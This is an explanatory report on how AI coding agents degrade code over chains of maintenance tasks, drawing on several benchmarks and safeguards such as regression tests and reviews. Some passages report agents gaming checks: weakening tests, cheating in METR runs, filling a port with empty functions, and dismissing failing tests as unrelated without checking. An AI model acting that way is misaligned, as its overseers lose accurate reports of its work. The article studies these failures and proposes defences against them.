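Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and grows with each "if" or loop. Each function gets a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10:

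$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Suppose the billing service has nine small functions, each with a complexity of 4, 16 lines and therefore a mass of 16. Its invoice function has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 200. Erosion is 200 divided by the total mass of 344, or 0.58. If an agent handles every new tax rule by adding branches to the invoice function, and that function grows to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.71, even if every invoice is still correct.

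Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 extended the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, adding nearly identical branches for each new option. Programs usually become more complex as they gain features, but Orlanski and colleagues found that complexity rose more slowly in 473 open-source projects.

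The core tests passed at 64.6 percent of checkpoints at the start but only 35.5 percent at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may simply be harder, and no agent attempted them on a clean program, so these results don't show how much of the fall came from the agents' earlier changes.

The researchers then tried to prevent the decline with better instructions. The plain prompt told the agent to solve the problem. An "anti-slop" prompt listed kinds of wordy and over-engineered code to avoid, and a "plan-first" prompt required the agent to write a plan before writing any code.

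| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
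| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code cleaner at the start, but it still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. Cleaner code also didn't lead to more solved checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 with the anti-slop prompt instead of 29. That difference could be partly luck, but the table shows no sign that lower erosion helped agents within the three to eight checkpoints of a problem. It may help over a longer run, or it may help human readers more than agents. A team that adds code quality rules to its instruction file should expect cleaner code at the start and keep measuring after that.

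### The same tasks, alone and in sequence

In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents attempt the same tasks both on the developers' code and on top of their own earlier work, so harder tasks can't explain a difference between the two scores. SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench lack this comparison.

The benchmark has 98 tasks from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Single commits are often trivial, and a full release can bundle hundreds of them, so the researchers grouped related commits into "milestones", each with one purpose. A typical milestone changes 27 files. Some milestones depend on others. The agent receives a milestone once it has submitted everything the milestone depends on, whether or not that work was correct.

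Each milestone gets two scores. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares those repairs with the damage:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. An average milestone has 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. An agent that makes 12 of the 17 pass and breaks nothing has a recall of 0.71, a precision of 1 and a score of 83 percent. If it also breaks 30 of the old tests, less than half a percent, precision falls to 0.30 and the score to 42 percent. One faulty line in a shared function can easily break 30 tests, so a score of 42 percent doesn't mean more than half of the agent's work is wrong.

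Agents scored above 80 percent when they did the milestones separately. When they did them in sequence, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03 percent. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent. Agents passed every test on very few milestones (13.37 percent at best, by Gemini 3 Pro), and most of those came early in the sequence.

Low precision caused most of the trouble. The agents kept adding new behaviour at a nearly steady rate, but the damage to old behaviour accumulated, and a growing share of the failures in later milestones were left over from earlier ones. A manager who counted only delivered features would see steady progress and not notice that old features were broken until customers complained.

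SWE-Milestone's seven projects are a small sample. Cuadron and Gupta put the margin of error at about 30 percentage points for SWE-Milestone, 16 for SlopCodeBench and 6 for their own benchmark. The drop in SWE-Milestone is still larger than its margin and appeared in all seven projects, so there is good evidence that it is real, but its size is less certain. The models tested are also old. The newest, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early 2026.

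### Marcus's argument and the newest models

Marcus reads SWE-CI as support for his earlier warning that maintaining AI-written code would be harder than writing it. He quotes Chris Laub's summary on X, which claims that the agents "failed spectacularly" and that AI collapses when it has to maintain code for eight months. He also points to a Financial Times report that Amazon called an engineering meeting after outages related to AI. He concedes that some of the latest systems did better than earlier ones, but says even a few errors can be deadly in a critical system. He expects that for a long time AI will write most code and people will fix the problems it causes.

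The summary Marcus quotes overstates the result. No agent worked on a project for eight months, and one broken test in 20 rounds is enough to lose a clean record. Chen and colleagues also found, though Marcus only touches on it, that each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and that the models released in 2026 improved the most.

That improvement has continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 between May and September 2026, and Cuadron and Gupta tested all three on the same chains. The table shows seven of their ten models. A chain counts as complete if every test passes after the last request, even if something broke earlier and was later fixed. The last column applies the constant-risk formula to the share of chains with a regression.

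| Model | Chains complete at the end | Chains without any fault | Chains with a regression | Implied regression risk per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 2.8% |
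| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 2.7% |

The share of chains in which an Opus model broke something fell by almost half in four months. Opus 5.5's rate of 1.3 percent per step is close to the 1.4 percent for Opus 4.6 in SWE-CI, but SWE-CI uses different tasks and rules, so the similarity doesn't mean that progress stopped between those models.

Progress on SlopCodeBench has been much slower. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, includes several models released since June.

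| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
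| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3 percent of the checkpoints, only three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5. Newer Claude models have improved on Opus 4.7 but haven't overtaken GPT-5.5. Higher effort makes the code less eroded but doesn't reliably make it more correct. The results may differ from those on the chains because Cuadron and Gupta had their specifications checked against the hidden tests and rewritten where something was missing, while SlopCodeBench deliberately leaves some unusual cases for the agent to work out.

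*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent agents on 73 features in four languages, with each feature built up over two to ten stages. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, which develops one of the ten models. Each agent worked on a whole feature in a single conversation. Agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages, but only 28.5 percent of features worked as a whole at the end. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6 and 49.3 percent. Agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2 percent of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6 percent of the time after failing one. This is another sign that failures cluster, although the comparison doesn't correct for features that are hard throughout.

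Unlike SWE-Milestone, Wang and colleagues found broken old behaviour in only 3.3 percent of the features whose new behaviour worked. This may be partly because they looked only at successful features, which probably had the agents' most careful work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder? (2026)* measures what later agents achieve after each accepted change to address whether agents mostly damage old code or mostly build on their own mistakes.

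Marcus's general claim that agents can't maintain code is weaker now than it was in March, because the best model now finishes two-thirds of chains with every test passing. His argument about critical systems has held up better, since even Opus 5.5 breaks something in almost a quarter of 20-request chains.

### Building a sequential test from a team's own history

A team can measure this using its own private code history, which models are less likely to have seen in training than public projects. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce 14 to 19 percent of sampled changes almost word for word, though this didn't measurably help them complete chains of changes.

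The first step is to find usable changes. Cuadron and Gupta look for runs of commits that alter both the code and its tests, and they keep a run only if the new tests fail before the developers' change and pass after it. The billing service's 40 tickets a month might yield 20 such changes, or 240 in a year, which is enough for 12 chains of 20. The changes in a chain should build on each other. Tencent first split single feature requests into stages, but the stages were nearly independent and revealed little. In FeatureArc, a later stage shares about half of its changed files with earlier ones. For the billing service, successive changes to tax, discounts and refunds would make a better chain than a mixture of changes to tax rules and button colours.

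Next, the team pins the versions of all outside libraries, so that an update can't break the tests, and replays the developers' own changes in order. All tests collected so far should pass after each change. If a test fails because developers changed the behaviour on purpose, the team should stop using that test from then on. Deng and colleagues run every test three times and drop those whose results vary.

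The agent should get the original ticket, as it would in real use, but the team has to check that the ticket contains what the tests require. One way is to have an agent attempt each request separately on the developers' code, then have a developer read every failure. Cuadron and Gupta did this with two models, which together solved 78 percent of the specifications, and then examined the rest for missing requirements. Wang and colleagues kept only 73 of 100 automatically built tasks after screening and manual checks.

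For the main run, the agent starts from the oldest version and receives the tickets one at a time, each in a new conversation. For each ticket, it builds on the code it left after the previous one. After every change, a separate program that the agent can't access runs all the tests collected so far. The agent doesn't see the results, and the run continues after a failure. Developers don't repair the code at that point, because the team wants to learn what happens when nobody notices a mistake.

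The separate attempts on the developers' code also help the team tell whether an agent did worse late in a chain because of its earlier work or because the later tickets were harder. Suppose it solved 9 of the last 10 tickets when it attempted them separately, but only 6 in sequence. Its earlier work, plus some luck, explains the three-ticket difference. For each chain, the team should also record when the first regression appeared, how many changes later the agent repaired it, if ever, and how the cost per ticket changed.

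A team should spend money on more chains before repeating the same ones. For Opus 5.5, Cuadron and Gupta got 66.8 percent from one attempt per chain and 66.7 percent from eight. Even if all 12 chains finished without a fault, the team could be 95 percent confident only that the true fault-free rate for such chains is above 78 percent. That rate allows a risk of up to 1.2 percent per change under the constant-risk formula, or about three faults in a year of 240 changes.

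Tests written for single tickets can also miss faults that appear only when the changes are combined, such as a rounding error that shows up when the accounts close. At the end of each chain, the team can run a month of old invoices through both the agent's version and the developers' version and compare every amount. The team should explain any difference, even of a few cents, before letting an agent merge tax changes on its own.

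## Finding out why later changes fail

Suppose the billing team runs such a chain and finds that its agent fails later tickets that it can solve when it starts from the developers' code. One likely explanation is that an earlier change broke something, so the new ticket starts from code that already gives wrong results. The team then needs more tests and quick repairs. The other likely explanation is that the earlier changes all work but are hard to extend, for example because the tax rate for books is buried in the function that prints invoices. In that case the team needs design reviews and time to reorganise the code.

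### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues separate these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* with the SWE-Maintain benchmark. The benchmark has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode has three changes that the developers made, in order. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with its own. The instructions, model and hidden tests stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the earlier changes.

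Five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of results. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when working on their own code (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. The loss was 14.0 points when the tests from all earlier tasks also had to pass.

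Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tasks' tests before the agent started the new task. Success in the table means the new tests and all earlier ones pass.

| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
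| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, and the new task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests. Part of the 21.9-point gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that does the new task perfectly still fails if it leaves an old fault that nobody asked it to fix. But even when only the new task was scored, the agents solved it 7.6 points less often from these starting points.

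In 28 percent of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A real team would probably notice that, because the ticket would have no usable pull request. In another 38 percent, the code ran but gave wrong results, which is much easier to miss. These faults alone lowered success on the new task by 4.4 points.

The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed all earlier tests. The last row excludes 10 tasks that earlier changes had already solved and 18 that the researchers couldn't check, and its interval includes a loss of at most half a point. Broken behaviour therefore explains nearly all of the measured disadvantage in these projects.

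### One mistake, made twice

An episode from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs, shows how a fault spreads. A diff lists the differences between two versions of a file. The first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a string (text in memory) instead of from a file.

The developer wrapped the string in `StringIO`, a standard Python tool that makes a string behave like an open file. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split the string into lines instead. Splitting removes the characters that mark the end of each line, and the hidden tests failed. The agent couldn't see those tests, so it submitted the change.

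The second task was to let the library's main class, `PatchSet`, accept strings directly. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developer's code. Starting from its own code, it read the line-splitting function it had written earlier and repeated that approach. The old fault remained, and the new feature failed for the same reason.

Agents should usually follow the surrounding code, and a reviewer who compared the second change with that code would have found the two consistent. Running the first task's tests before starting the second task would have exposed the problem.

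### Agent code that had passed its tests

An experiment presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 seems to contradict the finding that working agent code is harmless. Its abstract, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, reports that the share of later tasks that agents solved was 1.0 to 13.0 percentage points lower on agents' code than on human code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and gives fuller results.

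The experiment started with 1,377 tasks from four coding benchmarks. For each task, the researchers emptied the functions that the developers' fix would change, keeping only the names and parameters, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and didn't already solve the benchmark task. The same model then attempted that task on both the original code and the agent's version. Because the agent's version had passed the existing tests, inherited test failures can't explain the difference in results.

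The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 2.5. Of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, 12 did worse on agent code, one did equally well and three did better. The largest gain, 6.2 points, came from only 16 tasks. Across the paper's roughly 2,560 pairs, agents solved about 53 percent on human code and 48 percent on agent code. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

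Patel and colleagues found that the length and complexity of the agent's first version didn't predict which later tasks would fail. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. In one web interface, an agent's rewrite disabled an option that the developers' version left active, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. No existing test covered this. The agent then disabled a newly added option in the same way, and all nine tests of the later task failed.

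This is broken behaviour too, although the code had passed every test, and it may explain many of the extra failures on agent code. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 292 pairs and only on the agent code in 162. If chance alone would produce equal numbers of both, agent code led to about 130 extra failures. A language model that examined the failures traced 54 of them directly to a changed input check or other altered behaviour, which would be about two-fifths of the 130. Nobody has established the reasons for the rest.

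### Whether the results conflict

Patel and colleagues also required old tests to keep passing, so their average loss of about 5 points is best compared with the gain of 2.7 points in SWE-Maintain. That gain's confidence interval excludes a 5-point loss, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in several other ways.

The projects in SWE-Maintain have a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the median change by a developer touches 17 lines in one file. In a small project, an agent can read most of the relevant code before editing, so a poor design may do little harm. The later tasks in the ICML experiment changed more than three files on average, and many came from large professional codebases. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark with the largest changes.

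The ICML experiment also used older models, which may have written worse code or handled it less well than newer models would. The models may have seen the developers' solutions in training. A remembered solution fits the developers' functions better than functions an agent has rewritten, which would make human code look easier to extend than it is.

SWE-Maintain's result also has a weakness, because the group that passes all earlier tests contains easier tasks. Starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3 percent of those tasks, compared with 23.7 percent in the group with failures. The comparison is fair for the easier tasks because agents attempted each one from both starting points, but agent code might still be a handicap on harder ones. The runs on agents' own histories were also 1.8 points ahead on the first task, where both runs start from identical code. If that lead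 wasn't luck, subtracting it reduces their advantage to 0.9 points, with an interval from about −2.3 to +4.3.

Cuadron and Gupta ran another paired test. They let agents retry each request until their code passed every test, then gave them the next request on both that code and the developers' code. Across eleven models, agents scored an average of 1 point worse on agent code, and the gap was clearly above zero for only three models. The gap didn't grow consistently between the fourth and the fourteenth request. The table shows these results beside those from the main benchmark run, where nobody corrected the agents' mistakes.

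| Model | Human code, all tests pass | Agent code, all tests pass | One earlier request still failing | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

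Some of the fall towards the right comes from later requests being harder. The comparison of human and agent code is also limited, because agents never produced a fully passing starting point for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, and most of the projects are small.

The experiments suggest that unrepaired faults do much more harm than awkward code, at least in small projects. A loss of several points on working agent code is still plausible for large projects and for refactoring. Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping old tests passing rather than reviewing agent code for style. That advice is reasonable for a small service with good tests, but their evidence is too narrow to justify dropping design review from a large one.

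Neither experiment supports using the usual code-quality measures to warn of later failures. In SWE-Maintain, the size and complexity of the agent's earlier change didn't predict when passing code would make the next task fail. Similarly, in SlopCodeBench, cleaner code didn't lead to more solved checkpoints.

### What a longer experiment would need

To settle the question, researchers would need chains of 20 or more changes in large projects, including refactoring and changes that span many files. They would run each later task from three starting points: the developers' code, the agent's unmodified code, and the agent's code with its faults repaired but its design kept. The repaired version would let them include the hard tasks that drop out when they study only code that passes.

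The sample would also have to be much larger. The interval around SWE-Maintain's 2.7 points extends about 3.3 points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 11 times as many pairs, or roughly 6,700. Several attempts per task would help distinguish a bad starting point from an unlucky run.

Some chains should include changes by both agents and people. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), people made 87.7 percent of the commits that later modified agent-written code. They may fix an agent's faults as they work, or find its code harder to work with than another agent would. Neither paired experiment tested people working on agents' code.

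The billing team can do this on a small scale with each ticket that the agent solved on the developers' code but failed in sequence. A developer repairs the older faults without reorganising the code, and the agent tries the ticket again a few times. If refunds for books now work, a broken earlier change caused the failure. If the agent still can't find the tax rate inside the invoice function, the design is the more likely cause.

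### Building on an undetected mistake

The mistake in python_unidiff is common. In Wang and colleagues' FeatureArc benchmark, agents extend one feature over several stages, and 72.9 percent of failed later stages involved a defect from an earlier stage. Hard features don't fully explain this, because among agents working on the same stage of the same feature, 72.6 percent passed the new tests after a successful previous stage and 29.0 percent after a failed one. Weaker agents fail more often at both stages, which may account for part of that gap.

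If two features give the same wrong result, or a new fix calls a function the agent wrote a few tickets ago, the maintainer should test that older function directly, because the agent probably won't question it. In FeatureArc, agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. They repaired it in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice.

Just telling an agent that something is wrong helps it repair more of its mistakes. The ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's study repaired 8 to 30 percent of newly failing tests by the next request when they received no message, and 28 to 60 percent after one message that verification had failed. Sending that message after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. After repairing a mistake, an agent failed the next request no more often than agents working on code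 that had been right all along.

The repairs carry some risk, since the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as rejecting the work three times without giving details. Asking the agent to check its own work is a poor substitute for this feedback, because even Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own wrong implementations.

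### Testing only the new feature

Agents often stop when their own tests pass, but those tests may cover too little or expect the wrong result. In FeatureArc, 73.8 percent of stages ended with a passing test that the agent had chosen. Of these stages, 52.7 percent passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages, so passing the agent's chosen test did little to predict passing the hidden ones.

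Some agents test a convenient part of the program instead of the route a user would take. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3 percent of failed runs, the agent either did this or had no relevant test of the user's route. For example, a test may call a new merging function directly while the live service still uses the old one. At the billing company, the equivalent would be a correct tax function that the invoice page never calls.

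Agents also miss tests that have become outdated without failing. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) attributes this to a cycle of running tests and fixing whatever fails. An agent that works this way has no reason to open a test that still passes, even if the behaviour it describes has changed.

A pull request that reports results only for its own new tests is a warning sign. Another is a note that a failing test is "unrelated" or failed before the change. Agents in FeatureArc gave this explanation for 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, but they had checked it by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

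The team should keep the tests from every ticket, run all of them after each change, and accept a claim that a test was already failing only if a run on the unchanged code confirms it. Cuadron and Gupta provide some direct evidence for keeping the tests where the agent can run them. When the project included the developers' tests for earlier requests, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had success rates 4 to 5 percentage points higher on the next requests. The tests helped partly by catching regressions and partly by showing which names and conventions the developers used.

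The team can also ask the agent to test every acceptance criterion. On the same FeatureArc stages, agents that tested all the criteria passed the hidden tests 50.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for agents that tested only some. Better agents may test more anyway, so the instruction may raise the pass rate by less than 12 points. A developer should still check the expected results in the tests, because the agent can get them wrong, as it did for the €2.97 invoice.

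### Searching too little of the codebase

An agent can fix the lines involved in a ticket and overlook others that need the same fix. In another SWE-Maintain episode, from the parse_crontab library, the task was to make Python 2 code run on Python 3. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent corrected only the places that the current task used. Its code passed the tests for two tasks in a row, but the developers later added code that relied on the shared names. On the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed because those names didn't exist.

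This also shows why SWE-Maintain's average shouldn't completely reassure a team. Among the 619 tasks where the agent's starting code passed all earlier tests, agents failed 36 that they could solve when starting from the developers' code. They also solved 53 that they couldn't solve from the developers' code. These successes outweighed the failures in the average, but they wouldn't fix the faults left by the failed tasks.

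A maintainer should look for a rule that has changed in one place but not in others, such as a new tax rate on books that applies to invoices but not to refunds. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, such inconsistencies were the main cause of 32.4 percent of failures on tasks that no model solved, compared with 2.6 percent on tasks that at least one model solved.

Unused code can mislead an agent in a similar way. In *RepoClean* (2026), agents told to remove obsolete code sometimes kept it or deleted code the program still needed. DeepSeek kept an outdated method for saving an object's state and then added a new method for restoring it.

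A sensible remedy is to make the agent list every place that reads or writes the affected data before it edits anything, and then test at least one complete route through the program. For the book rate, the test could issue an invoice, refund it and export both to the accounting system. The evidence is indirect, because these studies diagnosed the failures but didn't test such an instruction. Switching coding tools is less promising. Cuadron and Gupta ran four models in three other tools, and none of the models completed more chains.

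### Losing earlier decisions between sessions

Each ticket in SWE-Maintain starts a new conversation, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only from the code. An agent that wrote a function on Monday to round tax on each invoice line may write a second rounding function on Thursday. Typical signs that an agent has missed an earlier decision are duplicate helper functions, different names for the same thing, and calls to functions that don't exist.

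Keeping one long conversation doesn't solve the problem, since the agents in FeatureArc did so and still overlooked nearly all their earlier errors. Some of their changes also failed because a name the tests needed was missing. An earlier stage's specification had given 30.5 percent of those missing names.

In a long session, the conversation can outgrow what the model can process at once, and the tool may then compact it by replacing older parts with a summary. In FeatureArc, stages with compaction passed the new tests 5 to 6 points less often than stages without it that involved a similar amount of work. A failed previous stage was associated with a much larger drop of 47.6 points.

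The team should therefore record decisions in the project instead of relying on a conversation. A test that issues an invoice with three €0.99 lines and checks that the tax is €0.60 records the rounding rule and fails if a later change breaks it. An instruction file can explain why the rule exists, but Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that a team with limited time should fix failing behaviour before working on the agent's memory.

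## Checking each change before it is merged

A test that records the rounding rule protects the billing service only if it runs before every merge and blocks the merge when it fails. New tests for the change itself, automatic code analysis, review by a second model and review by a person can also catch faults at this point. All of these except human review use mainly machine time, so a team can apply them to every change and leave its human reviewers to look for the faults that remain.

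### All the earlier tests

Running all the earlier tests catches regressions in any behaviour those tests cover. The evidence for this check is strong. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents did no worse on their own code when it still passed the tests of earlier tasks. But the tests miss regressions in behaviour they don't cover. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, an agent's rewrite of a web interface passed every existing test but disabled one of the options. The billing service's old tax tests would also miss the wrong rounding.

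Machine time is cheap, but false test failures take up developers' attention. Suppose the billing service has 1,000 tests and each one fails by accident once in 10,000 runs. About 10 percent of full runs will then contain a false failure, or about four a month if the team makes 40 changes a month. Developers who see many false failures get used to merging despite failed tests. Continuous integration should therefore rerun each failed test on both the new code and the unchanged code, and treat a failure that appears only on the new code as real. The team can't leave this to the agent, because the agents in FeatureArc rarely checked the unchanged code before dismissing a failure as unrelated.

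### New tests, and who writes them

A new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as Milly's tests do. This confirms that the fix works, but only for the example in the test. It takes little extra work because the agent can write the test along with the fix.

The check misses any fault that comes from misunderstanding the ticket. The agent's test for the €2.97 invoice passed it even though the expected amount was wrong. If the same agent writes the fix and the test and decides that the result is good enough, a misunderstanding goes uncaught at all three steps.

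A second reason for separating these jobs is that an agent can also reach a passing result by weakening the test. Training that rewards a model for passing tests gives the same reward for a weak test as for a good fix. Agents do take such shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of METR's runs, and Sumner's agents began filling the Bun port with empty functions. METR's test tasks and a rewrite of half a million lines are unusual work, so these cases don't give a rate for ordinary tickets, but the precautions are cheap:

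- The agent may add tests, but a person must approve any change that edits, skips or deletes an existing one.
- Continuous integration runs the tests in a place where the agent can't alter them, and the reviewer reads that result instead of the agent's summary.
- For risky code, a developer or a second agent that hasn't seen the fix writes at least one test from the acceptance criteria.

A team can also check how well its tests catch errors by using mutation testing. A program puts small errors into the changed lines, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and checks that at least one test fails each time. If none does, the tests are too weak. Each error needs its own test run, so mutation testing is more worthwhile for code such as tax calculations than for button labels.

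### Static and security analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists three methods: fixed rules, known patterns, and data-flow analysis, which traces a value through the program. For example, if text from a web form can reach a database command unchanged, an attacker could type a command into the form. Other scanners look for passwords left in the code or for outside libraries with known security holes. The analyser doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right test case, so it can find weaknesses in code that passes every test, as the studies cited by Voria and colleagues did.

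An analyser has no rules for most of what a business requires. It can pass code that is tidy and secure but rounds tax incorrectly. It can also pass a page that shows one customer another customer's invoice, unless someone has written down who may see what.

The scan usually takes minutes, and its main drawback is again false alarms. An older codebase may produce thousands of warnings on the first run, so a team should block only changes that add new ones. Many analysers let a programmer silence a warning with a comment in the code. An agent can do that too, so silencing a warning should need a person's approval, as editing a test does.

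### Review by a second model

A reviewing model reads the change and the surrounding code and comments on possible faults. Unlike an analyser, it can detect when a function does something other than what the ticket described. Estimates of how well this works vary a lot, and many come from companies that sell the tools. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the complaint that every vendor that publishes a benchmark ranks first on it.

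*Code Review Agent Benchmark* presents c-CRAB, which was developed mostly by university researchers, with one author from the code-analysis company SonarSource. Each test in the benchmark is based on a comment that a human reviewer made on a real pull request. A review tool comments on the same pull request, a coding agent revises the code according to those comments, and the test checks whether the revision fixes the problem the human noticed. Four tools (PR-Agent, Devin Review, Claude Code and Codex) together passed only about 40 percent of the tests.

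The scoring is strict. In one case, a human reviewer had said a database field was too short and asked for a type with no limit. Claude Code also flagged the short limit, but it failed because it suggested a longer limit instead. The tools also got no credit for valid problems that the human reviewers hadn't mentioned. So the 40 percent measures overlap with human reviewers, not the share of all faults found, and it suggests that a model and a person catch more together than either would alone.

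*CodeReviewBench* has better data on false alarms, though two of its authors work for the review vendors Greptile and Augment. Experts examined 150 comments by review tools without knowing how the developers had responded, and judged that 60.7 percent pointed to real issues. At that rate, if a tool leaves three comments on each of the billing service's 40 monthly changes, about 47 of the 120 will be false alarms. At five minutes each, they will take nearly four hours of a developer's time each month. Human reviewers raise far fewer false alarms. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of agents' instruction files, confirmed only 25 of 1,987 substantive comments as false, or 1.3 percent. Instruction files differ from code, and the study excluded trivial comments, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

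Adding reviewing models helps only if they make different mistakes. If one model catches 60 of 100 wrong changes, an equally skilled second model would catch 24 of the other 40 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, but none if it missed the same changes. A model that reviews its own work is the extreme case, and in Cuadron and Gupta's study even Claude Opus 5.5 accepted most of its own wrong implementations. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same work, as the ten models in that study did.

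Some reviewers catch issues that others miss. Experts working on *CodeReviewBench* listed 136 issues in 50 pull requests, and only 6 were missed by all 20 tools. Running 20 reviewers and reading all their comments is less practical than using one reviewing model from a different company than the model that wrote the code. The reviewer should get the ticket and acceptance criteria but not the writing model's explanation, which might lead it to the same mistake. It still can't check the change against requirements that nobody wrote down, such as a tax rule.

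### Human review when output doubles

A person can know the unwritten rule and can also decide that a change doesn't belong in the product. The maintainers in METR's merge study rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests. But people also miss problems. When experts repeatedly reviewed the same 50 pull requests for *CodeReviewBench*, they found real issues on each new pass that had been missed on the previous one. The main limit on human review is time, because agents can multiply the number of changes much faster than a company can train reviewers.

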